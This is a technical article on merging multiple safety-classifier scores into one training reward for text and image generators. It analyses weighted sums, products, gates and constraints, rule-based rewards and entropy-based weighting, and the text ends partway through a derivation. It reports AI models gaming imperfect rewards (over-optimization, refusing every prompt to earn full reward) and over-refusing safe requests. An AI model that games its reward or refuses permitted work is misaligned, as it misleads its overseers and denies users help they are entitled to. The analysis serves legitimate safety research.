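# Combining several safety classifiers into one training objective for generative models

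## How several safety scores become one objective

Companies that offer text and image models commonly check their outputs with safety classifiers. A safety classifier is a model, or a prompted grader, that scores an output for one kind of harm or one safety rule. The property it measures, such as absence of sexual content, is called a criterion. Developers can also use these classifiers in training. The generator (the text or image model) produces outputs, the classifiers score them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator so that later outputs score better. The algorithm needs a single quantity to raise or lower, called the objective, so a developer with several classifiers has to write a formula that combines their scores. The formula determines how much more of one harm is acceptable in exchange for less of another, and two formulas that are both called averaging can set this trade-off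 in opposite ways.

### What a safety classifier returns

OpenAI's public moderation service is a typical case. For each of 13 categories, it returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence that the content belongs to the category. Six categories, covering violence, sexual content and self-harm, work for both images and text. The other seven work only for text, and the service returns 0 for all of them when it receives an image without text. A developer who averaged the 13 scores would be treating those zeros as evidence that the image is safe. An image with 0.9 for violence and 0 elsewhere would average 0.07.

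Other classifiers are language models that write out a verdict. The Qwen team's Qwen3Guard (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025) labels a text safe, controversial or unsafe, identifies the category of harm and, for a response, indicates whether it is a refusal. Such a verdict is easy to convert into a number. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, divides the probability that a guard model gives to the word "safe" by the sum of the probabilities it gives to "safe" and "unsafe". One minus the result is a harm probability. Below, p₁, …, pₖ are the harm probabilities that k classifiers give to one output.

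These scores are only approximately probabilities. If a classifier were perfectly calibrated, 30% of the outputs it scored at 0.30 would be harmful. Miscalibration is usually measured by expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an error of 0.0875 for its own guard model and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, so a score of 0.30 may not mean the same thing from different classifiers.

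Accuracy also varies within a single product. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, for each category on text: 0.950 for sexual content, 0.875 for violence, 0.841 for self-harm and 0.673 for instructions for self-harm. That measure depends partly on how common each harm is in the test data, so the gaps are a rough guide to differences in accuracy. Still, equal weights would give the least reliable score as much influence on the generator as the most reliable one.

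### From a score to a trained generator

If the objective is a loss, a number that training lowers, the basic method is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss L is the direction in which a small change to the generator's parameters θ would raise L fastest, and each training step moves a short distance η the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Backpropagating a safety score to the generator's parameters requires every step between them to be differentiable. Pixels are continuous, so an image classifier can in principle supply this gradient. Text consists of discrete tokens that the generator picks by sampling, and the gradient can't pass through that step.

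Reinforcement learning avoids the break. The generator samples outputs, each output receives a reward (a loss with its sign changed), and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring outputs more probable. Many versions sample several outputs for the same prompt and use each output's advantage, which is how much better it scored than the others.

Every classifier makes mistakes, and a generator that trains hard on a score will drift toward outputs where the mistakes are in its favour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the technique, describes the resulting loss of quality as over-optimization, and names the most common remedy as of 2026: a penalty on the distance between the generator and a reference model, usually the same generator as it stood before this stage of training. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, training maximizes

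average of [ r(x, y) − β KL(π, π₀) ]

where r(x, y) is the reward of output y for prompt x, π is the generator, π₀ is the reference model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities of π have moved from those of π₀. The constant β sets the price of moving. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) writes the same trade-off for flow matching, a technique behind many image generators.

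In the ideal solution to this problem, the trained generator gives each output its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The larger the difference between two outputs' rewards, the more training changes their relative odds. The result therefore depends on the size of the reward gaps a merging formula produces, as well as how it ranks outputs.

The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on a single safety classifier, which avoids the problem of combining scores. The reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard judged both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. With the model's reasoning mode switched off, the share of responses judged safe by WildGuard, a separate classifier not used in training, rose from 64.7% to 100.0%. Refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The reward is clearly missing a criterion, because the training prompts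 all came from harmful categories and the model could earn full reward by refusing every one. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives only one refusal rate for a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts, so it doesn't show how many of the refusals were over-refusals, meaning refusals of requests that the policy allows.

### The merging rules

Researchers call any rule that turns several scores into one number a scalarization. The simplest is the weighted sum,

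w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

with fixed weights that the developer sets by hand or fits to a written policy. Equal weights of 1/k give the average. The weights act as exchange rates. With equal ones, a fall of 0.10 in sexual content pays for a rise of 0.10 in self-harm, whether self-harm rises from 0.01 or from 0.75.

The worst-score rule trains the model to lower only the largest harm probability, max(p₁, …, pₖ). Low probabilities on other criteria can't offset a high one, but reducing them doesn't improve the score either. An output with probabilities (0.30, 0.02, 0.02) gets the same score as one with (0.30, 0.30, 0.30).

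A product multiplies the probabilities of being safe,

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

and training raises the result. One factor near zero pulls the whole product to near zero, however good the rest are. The factors need not all concern harm: developers have also used helpfulness multiplied by safety as a training reward.

With a gate, the reward depends on a condition checked before any scoring. The Qwen team's second experiment is an example. They used another model's helpfulness score as the reward, but capped it at −10 if Qwen3Guard found the reasoning or the answer unsafe, and at −5 if the answer was a refusal. Refusals fell to 5.3%, below their starting rate, and WildGuard still classified 98.1% of responses as safe. A stricter judge, a large Qwen model prompted to assess safety, rated 86.5% as safe, compared with 99.7% for the model trained on the guard's verdict alone. The gate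 therefore removed nearly all the refusals but reduced safety, by an amount that depends heavily on which judge is used.

A constraint prevents a criterion from being traded against the others. The developer sets a limit cᵢ for each classifier and optimizes a main objective, such as helpfulness, among the generators that satisfy pᵢ ≤ cᵢ for every i. The algorithm still needs a single number to optimize, so a standard method adds a penalty λᵢ(pᵢ − cᵢ) to the loss for each limit. The weight λᵢ, called the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the constraint is broken and falls while it is met. At any given moment the loss looks like a weighted sum, but the developer chooses only the limits, and the weights are adjusted during training.

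### One example under each rule

Suppose three classifiers, for violence, sexual content and self-harm in that order, score three candidate outputs.

- A: (0.30, 0.30, 0.30)
- B: (0.01, 0.01, 0.75)
- C: (0.50, 0.02, 0.28)

A is mildly suspect on all three criteria. B is almost entirely safe on two of them and probably harmful on the third. C has an even chance of being violent.

| Rule | A | B | C | Best |
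|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability (lower is better) | 0.300 | 0.257 | 0.267 | B |
| Worst score (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 | A |
| Average log loss (lower is better) | 0.357 | 0.469 | 0.347 | C |
| Product of safe probabilities (higher is better) | 0.343 | 0.245 | 0.353 | C |
| Limit of 0.4 on every classifier | met | broken | broken | A |

Each of the three outputs ranks first under some rule. B ranks first under the average, even though it is the most likely to contain self-harm, because its other two scores are near zero and offset its self-harm score of 0.75. If self-harm gets half the total weight and the other two scores get a quarter each, A scores 0.30, B 0.38 and C 0.27, so C ranks first with the lowest score.

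The log loss in the third row is −ln(1 − p), the usual training loss of a classifier when the right answer is "safe". A developer who says "we average the classifier losses" may well mean this, and it gives a different winner from averaging the probabilities. The reason takes one line of algebra. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so

average of −ln(1 − pᵢ) = −(1/k) × ln[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)]

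The right-hand side falls exactly when the product rises, so averaging log losses ranks outputs by the product of their probabilities of being safe. The third and fourth rows of the table must therefore always give the same order. "Averaging the losses" can mean at least two different rules, depending on what the developer counts as the loss.

The derivative of the log loss is 1/(1 − p), which is about 1 at p = 0.01 and 4 at p = 0.75. In output B, a small reduction in the self-harm score therefore lowers the loss about four times as much as an equal reduction in the violence score, while under the plain average the two reductions count equally. Calibration errors also change the log loss more at high scores. If B's self-harm score should be 0.85 instead of 0.75, the log loss on that criterion is too low by 0.51, compared with 0.11 for a score that should be 0.11 instead of 0.01.

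A third option is to average logits, the raw scores that many classifiers compute before converting them to probabilities. For safety, the logit is ln[(1 − p)/p]. The average logits are 0.85 for A, 2.70 for B and 1.61 for C, so B returns to first place by a wide margin. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example with two properties. A response with a 0.9 chance of being good on each property has the same summed logit as one with chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Summing log-probabilities instead favours the balanced response, whose product of probabilities is about 1.8 times as large.

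They argue that summing the logs of the scores is the right rule when the goal is an output that is good on all properties at once. Summing the logs is equivalent to multiplying the scores, and the product is the probability that the output is good on every property. They explicitly assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on each property is independent of the judgements on the others. Without some such assumption, they note, the joint probability can't be recovered from the separate scores.

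Safety classifiers' judgements are probably not independent, because the harms they detect can overlap. In OpenAI's moderation categories, violence includes depictions of physical injury and self-harm includes depictions of cutting, so a single picture can count under both. Output A scores 0.30 on each of three harms. If the harms never occur together, the chance that it is entirely safe is one minus the sum of the scores, or 0.10. If the judgements are independent, the chance is the product 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343. If the harms always occur together, it is one minus the worst score, or 0.70. Ranking outputs by the average (which gives the same order as the sum), the product or the worst score can therefore each be correct for the requirement "no harm of any kind", depending on how the harms overlap, which a developer could check against labelled data.

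Wang and colleagues also compared a weighted sum of raw rewards, using the best of nine weightings, with a sum of logs. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model on reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the sum of logs, they measured each reward against a reference response, so "good" meant better than the reference. They counted a response as a success only if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The sum of logs succeeded more often, both after reinforcement learning and when they drew up to 191 responses and kept the best one. Because success required doing well on both properties, this is good evidence that the sum of logs favors such responses, as its derivation predicts, but the experiment didn't test whether developers should want that.

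The product and its logarithm put outputs in the same order, but they are not interchangeable as rewards. With β set to 1, A's odds against B rise by a factor of 1.10 if the reward is the product and 1.40 if it is the logarithm.

### Conflict and the Pareto front

Going from A to B lowers violence and sexual content but raises self-harm. This is a conflict, meaning that a change that improves one criterion worsens another. If a generator learns to produce B instead of A, its average harm falls from 0.300 to 0.257, so the training curve shows progress even though the self-harm score rises from 0.30 to 0.75.

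Some comparisons involve no conflict because one output dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to whole generators, so a generator is Pareto optimal if no other dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no criterion can improve without another getting worse. Among A, B and C, all three are on the front because each beats each of the others on at least one criterion. An output at (0.35, 0.30, 0.30) would not be on the front, because A dominates it.

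The best point on the Pareto front depends on what the developer wants, so it can't be calculated from the scores alone. The developer's choice of merging rule brings that preference into training, whether or not they intend it to.

A weighted sum with positive weights always selects a point on the front, but it may be unable to select some points there. Suppose three outputs score (0.10, 0.90), (0.90, 0.10) and (0.55, 0.55) on two criteria, where lower scores are better. Neither of the lopsided outputs dominates the balanced one. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced output's weighted sum is always 0.55, while at least one of the lopsided outputs has a weighted sum of 0.50 or less, so no choice of weights selects the balanced output. The worst-score rule does select it, and it is the only output that meets a limit of 0.6 on each criterion.

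The criteria can also conflict within a single training step. Each criterion has its own gradient, and Chen and colleagues stress that when these gradients point in opposing directions, there may be no step that improves every criterion. In that case, the weights determine which criteria fail to improve.

### Averaging over criteria, prompts and directions

So far, each average has combined one output's scores across criteria. Training also averages over outputs and over prompts, so "we average the safety signals" could refer to any of the three. Lu and Jiang (2026) describe the usual order in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. A scalarization rule first turns each output's scores into one number. The objective is then the average of that number over the outputs the generator might produce and over the prompts in the training data.

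The order of combining the criteria and averaging over prompts doesn't matter for a weighted sum, but it does for other rules, such as taking the worst score. Suppose the generator's answer to one prompt scores 0.6 for violence and 0 for self-harm, and its answer to another scores 0 and 0.6. Taking the worst score of each answer and then averaging over the prompts gives 0.6. Averaging each criterion over the prompts and then taking the worst gives 0.3. The averages therefore meet a limit of 0.4, although both answers exceed it. A developer who writes "violence below 0.4" has to specify whether the limit applies to each output or to the mean.

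The remaining kind of average is over directions. Lu and Jiang note that developers can merge either rewards or gradients. The gradient of a weighted sum of losses is the weighted sum of their gradients, so under that rule the two approaches give the same result unless the developer alters the separate gradients before adding them, for example by rescaling each to the same length. Steering directions are a related case. A developer adds these vectors to a generator's internal calculations while it is producing an output, to push the output away from some kind of content. This leaves the generator's parameters unchanged and may not involve a loss at all.

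Correction vectors can cancel when averaged, but harm probabilities cannot, because they are never negative. If the correction for violence is (1, 0) and the correction for self-harm is (−1, 0.2), their average is (0, 0.1). The two corrections have lengths of 1.00 and 1.02, but their average has a length of 0.10, so the generator is corrected about a tenth as strongly as it would be by either one alone.

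## Rule-based rewards: weights fitted to a written policy

A developer who merges scores with a weighted sum needs weights, but a written safety policy doesn't contain any. It may rank a polite refusal above a lecture, and a lecture above instructions for a bomb, without specifying how much better each response is. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, showed how to turn such a ranking into weights. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the method since it launched GPT-4. For a later method, safe-completions, OpenAI multiplied the helpfulness and safety scores instead of adding them.

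### Splitting the policy into propositions

The method needs a content policy, which defines unsafe requests, and a behavior policy, which assigns each kind of request to a type of response. For their experiments, Mu and colleagues wrote a simplified content policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. They used three response types. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. In a soft refusal, used when users talk about harming themselves, the model acknowledges their emotional state but withholds methods. "Comply" means answering, and it covers both ordinary requests and borderline ones, such as classifying a hateful text.

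They then broke the behavior policy into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "it contains a short apology", "it uses judgmental language" or "it contains disallowed content". A language model acting as the grader reads the response and a prompt describing one proposition, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes the score. Each proposition is a small safety classifier, although many of them measure style rather than harm. The team used narrow questions because, in their experience, language models judge a single feature, such as whether there is an apology, more accurately than they rate a response against a whole policy.

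The researchers labelled 518 synthetic responses by hand and used them to improve the grader's prompts and measure its accuracy. Average accuracy across the propositions was 43.8% for the smallest of four graders, 68.1% and 74.8% for the next two, and 93.6% for the largest, a model of about GPT-4's size. The largest grader's accuracy still varied by proposition. It was 99.6% for threatening language, 96.9% for disallowed content and 82.9% for whether a response fully complied with the request.

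An average below 50% on yes-or-no questions is odd, but the separate figures suggest an explanation. On disallowed content, the smallest grader was right 7.4% of the time and the next one 92.5%. These add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if the first grader always gave one answer and the second always gave the other. If so, the second grader scored above 90% on the most serious proposition without detecting anything. When most responses in a test set are harmless, high accuracy is weak evidence that a classifier finds the harmful ones.

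The reward also uses five broader features. The researchers sorted responses into five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content. To get the probability of a class, they multiplied the probabilities of the propositions that define it and rescaled the results so that the five add up to one. With these classes included, there are 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. The total reward for a completion c (the generator's response) to a prompt p is

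R(p, c) = H(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

where H is the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φᵢ is a feature and each wᵢ is its weight. The formula is a weighted sum, but some of its terms are products, so it can reward a combination such as "apologizes, refuses and doesn't lecture" that a plain sum over propositions can't single out.

Each prompt first gets an automatic label for the type of response it calls for, and this label determines which features and weights apply. Human labels agreed with 96% of the automatic soft-refusal labels, 90% of the hard-refusal labels and 85% of the comply labels. When the label is wrong, the generator is rewarded under the wrong rules, for example for answering a request that it should have refused, and no choice of weights can correct this.

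### Fitting the weights

For each of about 6,700 safety-relevant prompts, Mu and colleagues had a model write four completions of known quality. For a request that called for a hard refusal, these could be one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one response that supplied the disallowed content. Automatic filters, including the graders themselves, checked that each completion had the intended traits. The policy then determined which completion in each pair was better, and the team chose the weights that minimized

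L(w) = average over pairs of max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

This is a hinge loss. A pair contributes nothing once the better completion scores at least 1 higher than the worse one, and otherwise contributes the shortfall. The helpfulness score stays fixed, so the weights need to grow only enough to outweigh it. OpenAI's stated aim was for the safety terms to enforce the policy's preferences and otherwise let the helpfulness model influence matters such as writing style. With so few weights, the fit took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough for a low error rate.

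An invented case with three propositions illustrates the arithmetic. The user makes a request that requires a hard refusal, and the policy ranks a polite refusal first, a judgmental refusal second and the disallowed answer last. The grader is certain about every proposition, so each feature is 0 or 1.

| Completion | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed content | Helpfulness score | Total after fitting |
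|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Judgmental refusal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Disallowed answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

With all weights at zero, helpfulness alone decides and the order is exactly backwards. The three pairs have losses of 1.3, 2.5 and 2.8, an average of 2.2. For the polite refusal to lead the judgmental one by 1, the weight on judgmental language must be −1.3 or lower. For the judgmental refusal to lead the disallowed answer by 1, the weight on refusing must then exceed the weight on disallowed content by at least 3.8. Many sets of weights satisfy both conditions. The one with the smallest sum of squares is 1.9 for refusing, −1.3 for judgmental language and −1.9 for disallowed content. (Mu and colleagues used weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights toward zero, so their procedure also preferred small ones.)

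The polite refusal leads the judgmental one by 1, which in turn leads the disallowed answer by 1. A ranking doesn't show how much worse one fault is than another, and this loss uses the same minimum lead for every pair. Training depends on the size of the lead as well as the order. A developer who considers bomb instructions a hundred times worse than a judgmental refusal would have to add that separately, for instance by requiring a larger lead in some pairs.

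### Conflicts missing from the comparison data

Suppose the generator produces a completion that apologizes, states that it can't help, and then supplies the content anyway. Its features are refuses 1, judgmental 0 and disallowed 1. If its helpfulness score is 2.0, its total is 2.0 + 1.9 − 1.9 = 2.0, which is higher than the judgmental refusal's 1.1, although under the policy it should be lower. The fit went wrong because every completion in the data either refused or supplied the content, never both. Those comparisons determine only the difference between the two weights, so the fit divided that difference evenly between a bonus for refusing and a penalty for disallowed content. The new completion receives both, and they cancel.

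Adding this response to the comparison data, ranked below the judgmental refusal, corrects the weights. The smallest solution becomes 0 for refusing, −1.3 for judgmental language and −3.8 for disallowed content. The penalty for disallowed content doubles and the bonus for refusing disappears, although neither the policy nor the harm has changed. A fitted weight is therefore a poor guide to how severe a harm is under the policy, because it depends on which comparisons the developer included.

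Mu and colleagues checked their fitted reward on held-out prompts before training the generator. Their error rate is the share of comparisons in which a flawed completion outranked the ideal one. With the largest grader, it was 0.28% for hard refusals, 0.51% for soft refusals and 1.52% for compliance. But this measure omits comparisons between two flawed completions. In the invented case, the polite refusal scores 2.1 and the mixed completion 2.0, so the measure would show no error, although the reward scores disallowed content above a rude refusal. Held-out prompts also don't help if their completions have the same gaps as the training set.

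The team's baseline, a model trained on human feedback, initially failed because of a gap in its safety data. Experienced annotators wrote or sampled four completions for each safety prompt and rated them from 1 to 7, and the team trained an ordinary reward model on the ratings. The first generator trained with that reward model refused every safe request in the test set. The annotators had been told to collect varied completions, but nobody had specified how often the completions for a safe prompt should include a refusal. Only a third of the data for safe prompts contained a refusal with a low rating, and across the whole set, good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one. The reward model therefore scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers, even though the safety data made up only 1% of its training comparisons. The researchers fixed this by replacing a flawed completion for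 every safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50.

They argue that rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the grader directly penalizes any unwarranted refusal that appears in training. That is true as long as some proposition describes the fault and has a suitable weight, but the weights also come from comparison data, as the mixed completion shows. The practical advantage is that a developer can generate the missing kind of completion and refit the weights in minutes, whereas the human-feedback team learned of its gap only after a full training run.

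### Results against human feedback

The researchers compared three generators trained by reinforcement learning. One used only helpfulness data, one added the repaired human safety ratings, and one used the helpfulness reward plus the fitted rules. Without knowing which model wrote each response, team members judged the responses to 283 requests that the model should answer and 70 that it should refuse outright.

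| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety feedback | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. The lead over human feedback is large compared with the standard errors of 0.7 and 1.3 points. The 1.3-point lead over the helpful-only model could easily be due to chance, since the standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8 points.

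Those two models differ much more on other tests. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, 96.0% of the rule-trained model's responses were free of disallowed content, compared with 69.3% for the helpful-only model. The team graded these responses with its own propositions, so the grader's errors could have inflated the score of the model trained with it. Llama Guard 2, an outside classifier from Meta, gave 95.2% and 85.7%. The ranking is the same but the gap is much smaller, mostly because the helpful-only model scored higher. On four general capability benchmarks, all three models scored within about two points of each other.

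The rule-trained model ranks best by F1 score, but F1 is itself a scalarization. It gives a point of safety and a point of helpfulness roughly equal value when both scores are near 100. The human-feedback model scored 2.7 points higher on safety and 12.3 points lower on willingness to answer safe requests. On a weighted sum of the two scores, it ranks higher if a point of safety counts for more than about 4.5 points of helpfulness. Someone responsible for a chatbot used by teenagers might well give safety more weight than that. On WildChat, the human-feedback model produced disallowed content in 0.2% of its responses and the rule-trained model in 4.0%. The experiment shows that fitted rules reached a different point on the trade-off, with far fewer over-refusals and a somewhat higher rate of unsafe responses.

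### What moved the balance

Most of the follow-up experiments used a smaller generator, trained with about 0.5% of the large model's computing power. In one of them, Mu and colleagues replaced the fitted weights with evenly spaced ones set by hand: 1 for an ideal response, 1/3 for an acceptable one, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical one and −1 for disallowed content. They tried these weights as they stood and multiplied by 10. The appendix table seems to have its safety and over-refusal headings swapped for most models. If the columns are read to match the accompanying text, the generator trained with fitted weights gave safe responses 94.5% of the time and answered 93.7% of safe requests. The hand-set weights gave 96.2% and 90.3%, and multiplying them by 10 gave 98.6% and 87.7%.

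Generators trained with hand-set weights were safer and refused more. Multiplying those weights by 10 keeps the five classes in the same order but makes the helpfulness score relatively less important, and it raised the share of hard refusals in the ideal style from 2.9% to 67.5% (fitted weights reached 76.7%). Two developers who agree on the ranking can therefore still get different generators if they scale the safety score differently relative to the helpfulness score. A larger weight also may not always make the generator meet the corresponding criterion more often.

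The mix of prompts acted as another set of weights. When the team changed the ratio of prompts the generator should refuse to prompts it should answer, the generator moved along a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. It handled soft refusals badly at first, when the training data had about one soft-refusal prompt for every four comply prompts. Using roughly equal numbers of each improved the style of soft refusals without hurting the other safety measures or requiring a change to the reward formula.

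Weaker graders mainly reduced helpfulness. As the grader grew, safety stayed about constant while over-refusals fell. The error rates of the fitted reward are consistent with this pattern. With the smallest grader, it ranked a flawed completion above the ideal one in 5.2% of comparisons for hard refusals and 32.7% of comparisons for requests the model should have answered. Evidently, a poor grader can still reward refusing, which is the easier behavior to recognize in this system.

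The rules could also correct an overcautious reward model. They cut over-refusals by 16 percentage points when added to the reward model trained on human safety ratings, and by about 10 when added to one trained on outdated safety data. Over-refusals rose slightly when the researchers dropped the helpfulness score for safety-relevant prompts, so that score had also helped keep the model from refusing too often.

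Mu and colleagues note that their policy covers only a few harms, and that they chose behavior that separates cleanly into propositions that are easy to judge. The quality of an essay doesn't separate this way, and for such tasks they suggest enforcing a few explicit rules and leaving the rest to human preferences. They also warn that having a language model judge safety reduces human supervision and may magnify the model's biases. They estimate that an unoptimized run of all the training steps for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take 80 days on a single A100 graphics processor, or 5 days on 16 of them.

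### Weights from the spread of the ratings

Fitting requires someone to specify which response is better in each pair. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed setting weights without that information. They start from a multi-head reward model, a single network with one output for each safety rule, and lower the weight of any rule whose ratings vary widely. They compare their method with equal weights, which they describe as a common choice and attribute to Mu and colleagues, among others. Mu and colleagues in fact fitted their weights, but equal weights are still the natural baseline.

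The measure of scatter is entropy. If a rule gives rating z to a share q(z) of responses, its entropy is

H = −Σ q(z) ln q(z)

with the sum taken over all the ratings that occur. A rule that gives 90% of responses one rating and 10% another has an entropy of 0.33. One that uses five ratings equally often has an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61, and one that rates every response the same has an entropy of 0. The weight of rule k is then

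wₖ = exp(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−Hⱼ/τ)

The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how much the formula reduces a rule's weight when its ratings are scattered. Li and colleagues set it to 2, which gives the rule with entropy 0.33 about 1.9 times the weight of the rule with entropy 1.61. At a temperature of 0.5 it would get 13 times the weight, and at a very high temperature all weights become equal. The default of 2 keeps the differences fairly small. If raters use only the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, every rule gets at least about 30% of the weight of any other.

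The main evidence for the formula is a correlation between the entropy of a rule's ratings and the rule's accuracy, meaning how often it gave the higher rating to the response people preferred. Li and colleagues chose ten safety rules from a pool of 100 with GPT-4's help, and had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate the responses in about 70,000 pairs on each rule. People had already marked one response in each pair as better. The correlation was −0.84 on one of the two source datasets, −0.96 on the other and −0.93 on both together. An earlier version of the work, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used 20 rules and a smaller rater and reported a correlation of −0.89. These correlations are strong, but each rests on 10 or 20 rules, and every rater was a Llama 3 model.

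Li and colleagues also offer a theorem about learning the weights from human preferences by gradient descent. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, which is small when the preferred response gets a much higher total than the other. For each pair, the gradient for wₖ is the difference between rule k's two ratings, multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. If the rule's ratings have no connection with which response people preferred, those differences average out to about zero, so a weight that starts near zero stays there. Li and colleagues conclude that high-entropy rules would end up with negligible weights anyway, so the formula gives these rules small weights from the start.

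The proof assumes that a rule's ratings have no connection with what people preferred, but high entropy doesn't establish that. Entropy measures how ratings are spread over all responses and ignores which response in a pair got the higher one. For example, a rule could give preferred responses 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0 equally often, and rejected ones 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 equally often. Its ratings would be spread evenly over ten values, with an entropy of 2.30, yet it would pick the right response every time. A rule that rates everything 0.9 has zero entropy and gets the largest possible weight, but can't tell any two responses apart. Li and colleagues discuss constant ratings and consider them unlikely from a capable rater. The theorem supports down-weighting uninformative rules, and the correlation links those rules to entropy.

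### The comparison with equal weights

Li and colleagues trained a multi-head model based on Llama3.1-8B and tested it on the safety tasks of RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The two columns differ only in the weights.

| Task | Equal weights | Entropy-based weights |
|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | 79.4% | 91.9% |
| Refusals, dangerous requests | 98.0% | 98.0% |
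| Refusals, offensive requests | 100% | 100% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| XSTest, should respond | 70.4% | 72.4% |
| All safety tasks | 85.5% | 88.5% |

Most of the three-point gain comes from Do Not Answer, a set of requests that a model should decline, and nearly all the rest comes from harmless requests that sound dangerous. Scores on the other three tasks were already almost as high as they could be. Random weights scored 84.2% overall, 1.3 points below equal weights, and a single randomly chosen rule scored 76.4%. On this benchmark, using several rules mattered more than how the researchers weighted them.

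A small neural network that chose the weights separately for each input reached 86.0%. The paper does not include a comparison with a single set of linear weights fitted to the human preferences, which would test the theorem most directly. If those weights did as well as the entropy-based ones, the formula's main benefit would be saving a fitting step.

In a second experiment, on a different base model, Li and colleagues report 83.1% for entropy-based weights and 77.7% for equal ones. The five task scores behind the 83.1% are identical to those the 2025 version gives for another run on the first base model. That run averaged only the five lowest-entropy rules, and its reported total is 87.3%. The same five scores on the same benchmark can't produce two different totals, so the second experiment is weak evidence until someone corrects the error.

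Li and colleagues also didn't use the combined reward to train a generator, so nobody has shown how well a model meets each criterion after optimizing for that reward. Mu and colleagues did measure the behavior of a model trained with their weights.

### A noisy rule for a grave harm

Lowering the weight of an unreliable score is sensible if the only aim is to predict which response people prefer. But a rule can be important even when its scores are unreliable, and the entropy formula only takes reliability into account. When Li and colleagues plotted the ratings for their ten rules, they singled out Rule 8, "Non-Encouragement of Violence", for its high entropy. The formula therefore gives that rule a relatively small weight, regardless of the developer's policy on violence.

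For example, suppose the rule on toxic language has an entropy of 0.5 and the rule on violence an entropy of 2.0. At the default temperature, their weights are 0.68 and 0.32. One response is courteous but encourages an attack, and is rated 0.9 for language and 0.2 for violence (higher is safer). Another is rude but peaceful, and is rated 0.5 and 0.9. The rude response scores higher with equal weights (0.70 to 0.55), but the response that encourages an attack scores higher with the entropy-based weights (0.68 to 0.63).

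The rule's ratings may be scattered partly because of its wording. Llama had to rate how far each response met the criterion "The response should condemn violence". An answer about cooking or tax returns neither condemns nor encourages violence, so a rater could reasonably give it any score. If that is what happened, the high entropy reflects an ambiguous criterion, and cutting the rule's weight weakens the protection without fixing the ambiguity. When graders were unreliable, Mu and colleagues instead compared each one with hand-labelled responses and rewrote its prompt until accuracy improved, before fitting any weights.

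## Nine merging methods compared: when the total rises and one criterion falls

The total can rise during training while one criterion gets worse, however a developer chooses the weights. Lu and Jiang call this cross-objective interference. They derived a formula for when it happens, then trained language models with nine merging methods to see how common it is. Almost all their criteria concerned accuracy, length and style, so applying the results to harm classifiers is an inference.

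### The covariance law

Covariance measures whether two quantities vary together. It is positive if outputs that are above average on one tend to be above average on the other, and negative if they tend to be below. The law states that a small training step improves a criterion if its score and the merged score have positive covariance across the generator's own outputs, and worsens it if the covariance is negative. In symbols,

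change in average rᵢ ≈ η × Cov(rᵢ, s)

where rᵢ is the reward for criterion i, s is the merged score, η is the size of the step, and the covariance is an average over prompts. Higher is better for both rᵢ and s.

The proof starts from the ideal solution of the KL-penalized objective, with the current generator as the reference model and β = 1/η. One step multiplies the probability p(y) of each output y by exp(ηs(y)) and rescales. When η is small, this is approximately

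new p(y) ≈ p(y) × [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)]

where s̄ is the current average of s. Outputs that score above average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Multiplying both sides by rᵢ(y) and adding over all outputs gives the new average of rᵢ. It differs from the old one by η times the average of rᵢ(y)(s(y) − s̄), which is the covariance.

For a weighted sum, s = w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ, and the covariance splits into one term per criterion:

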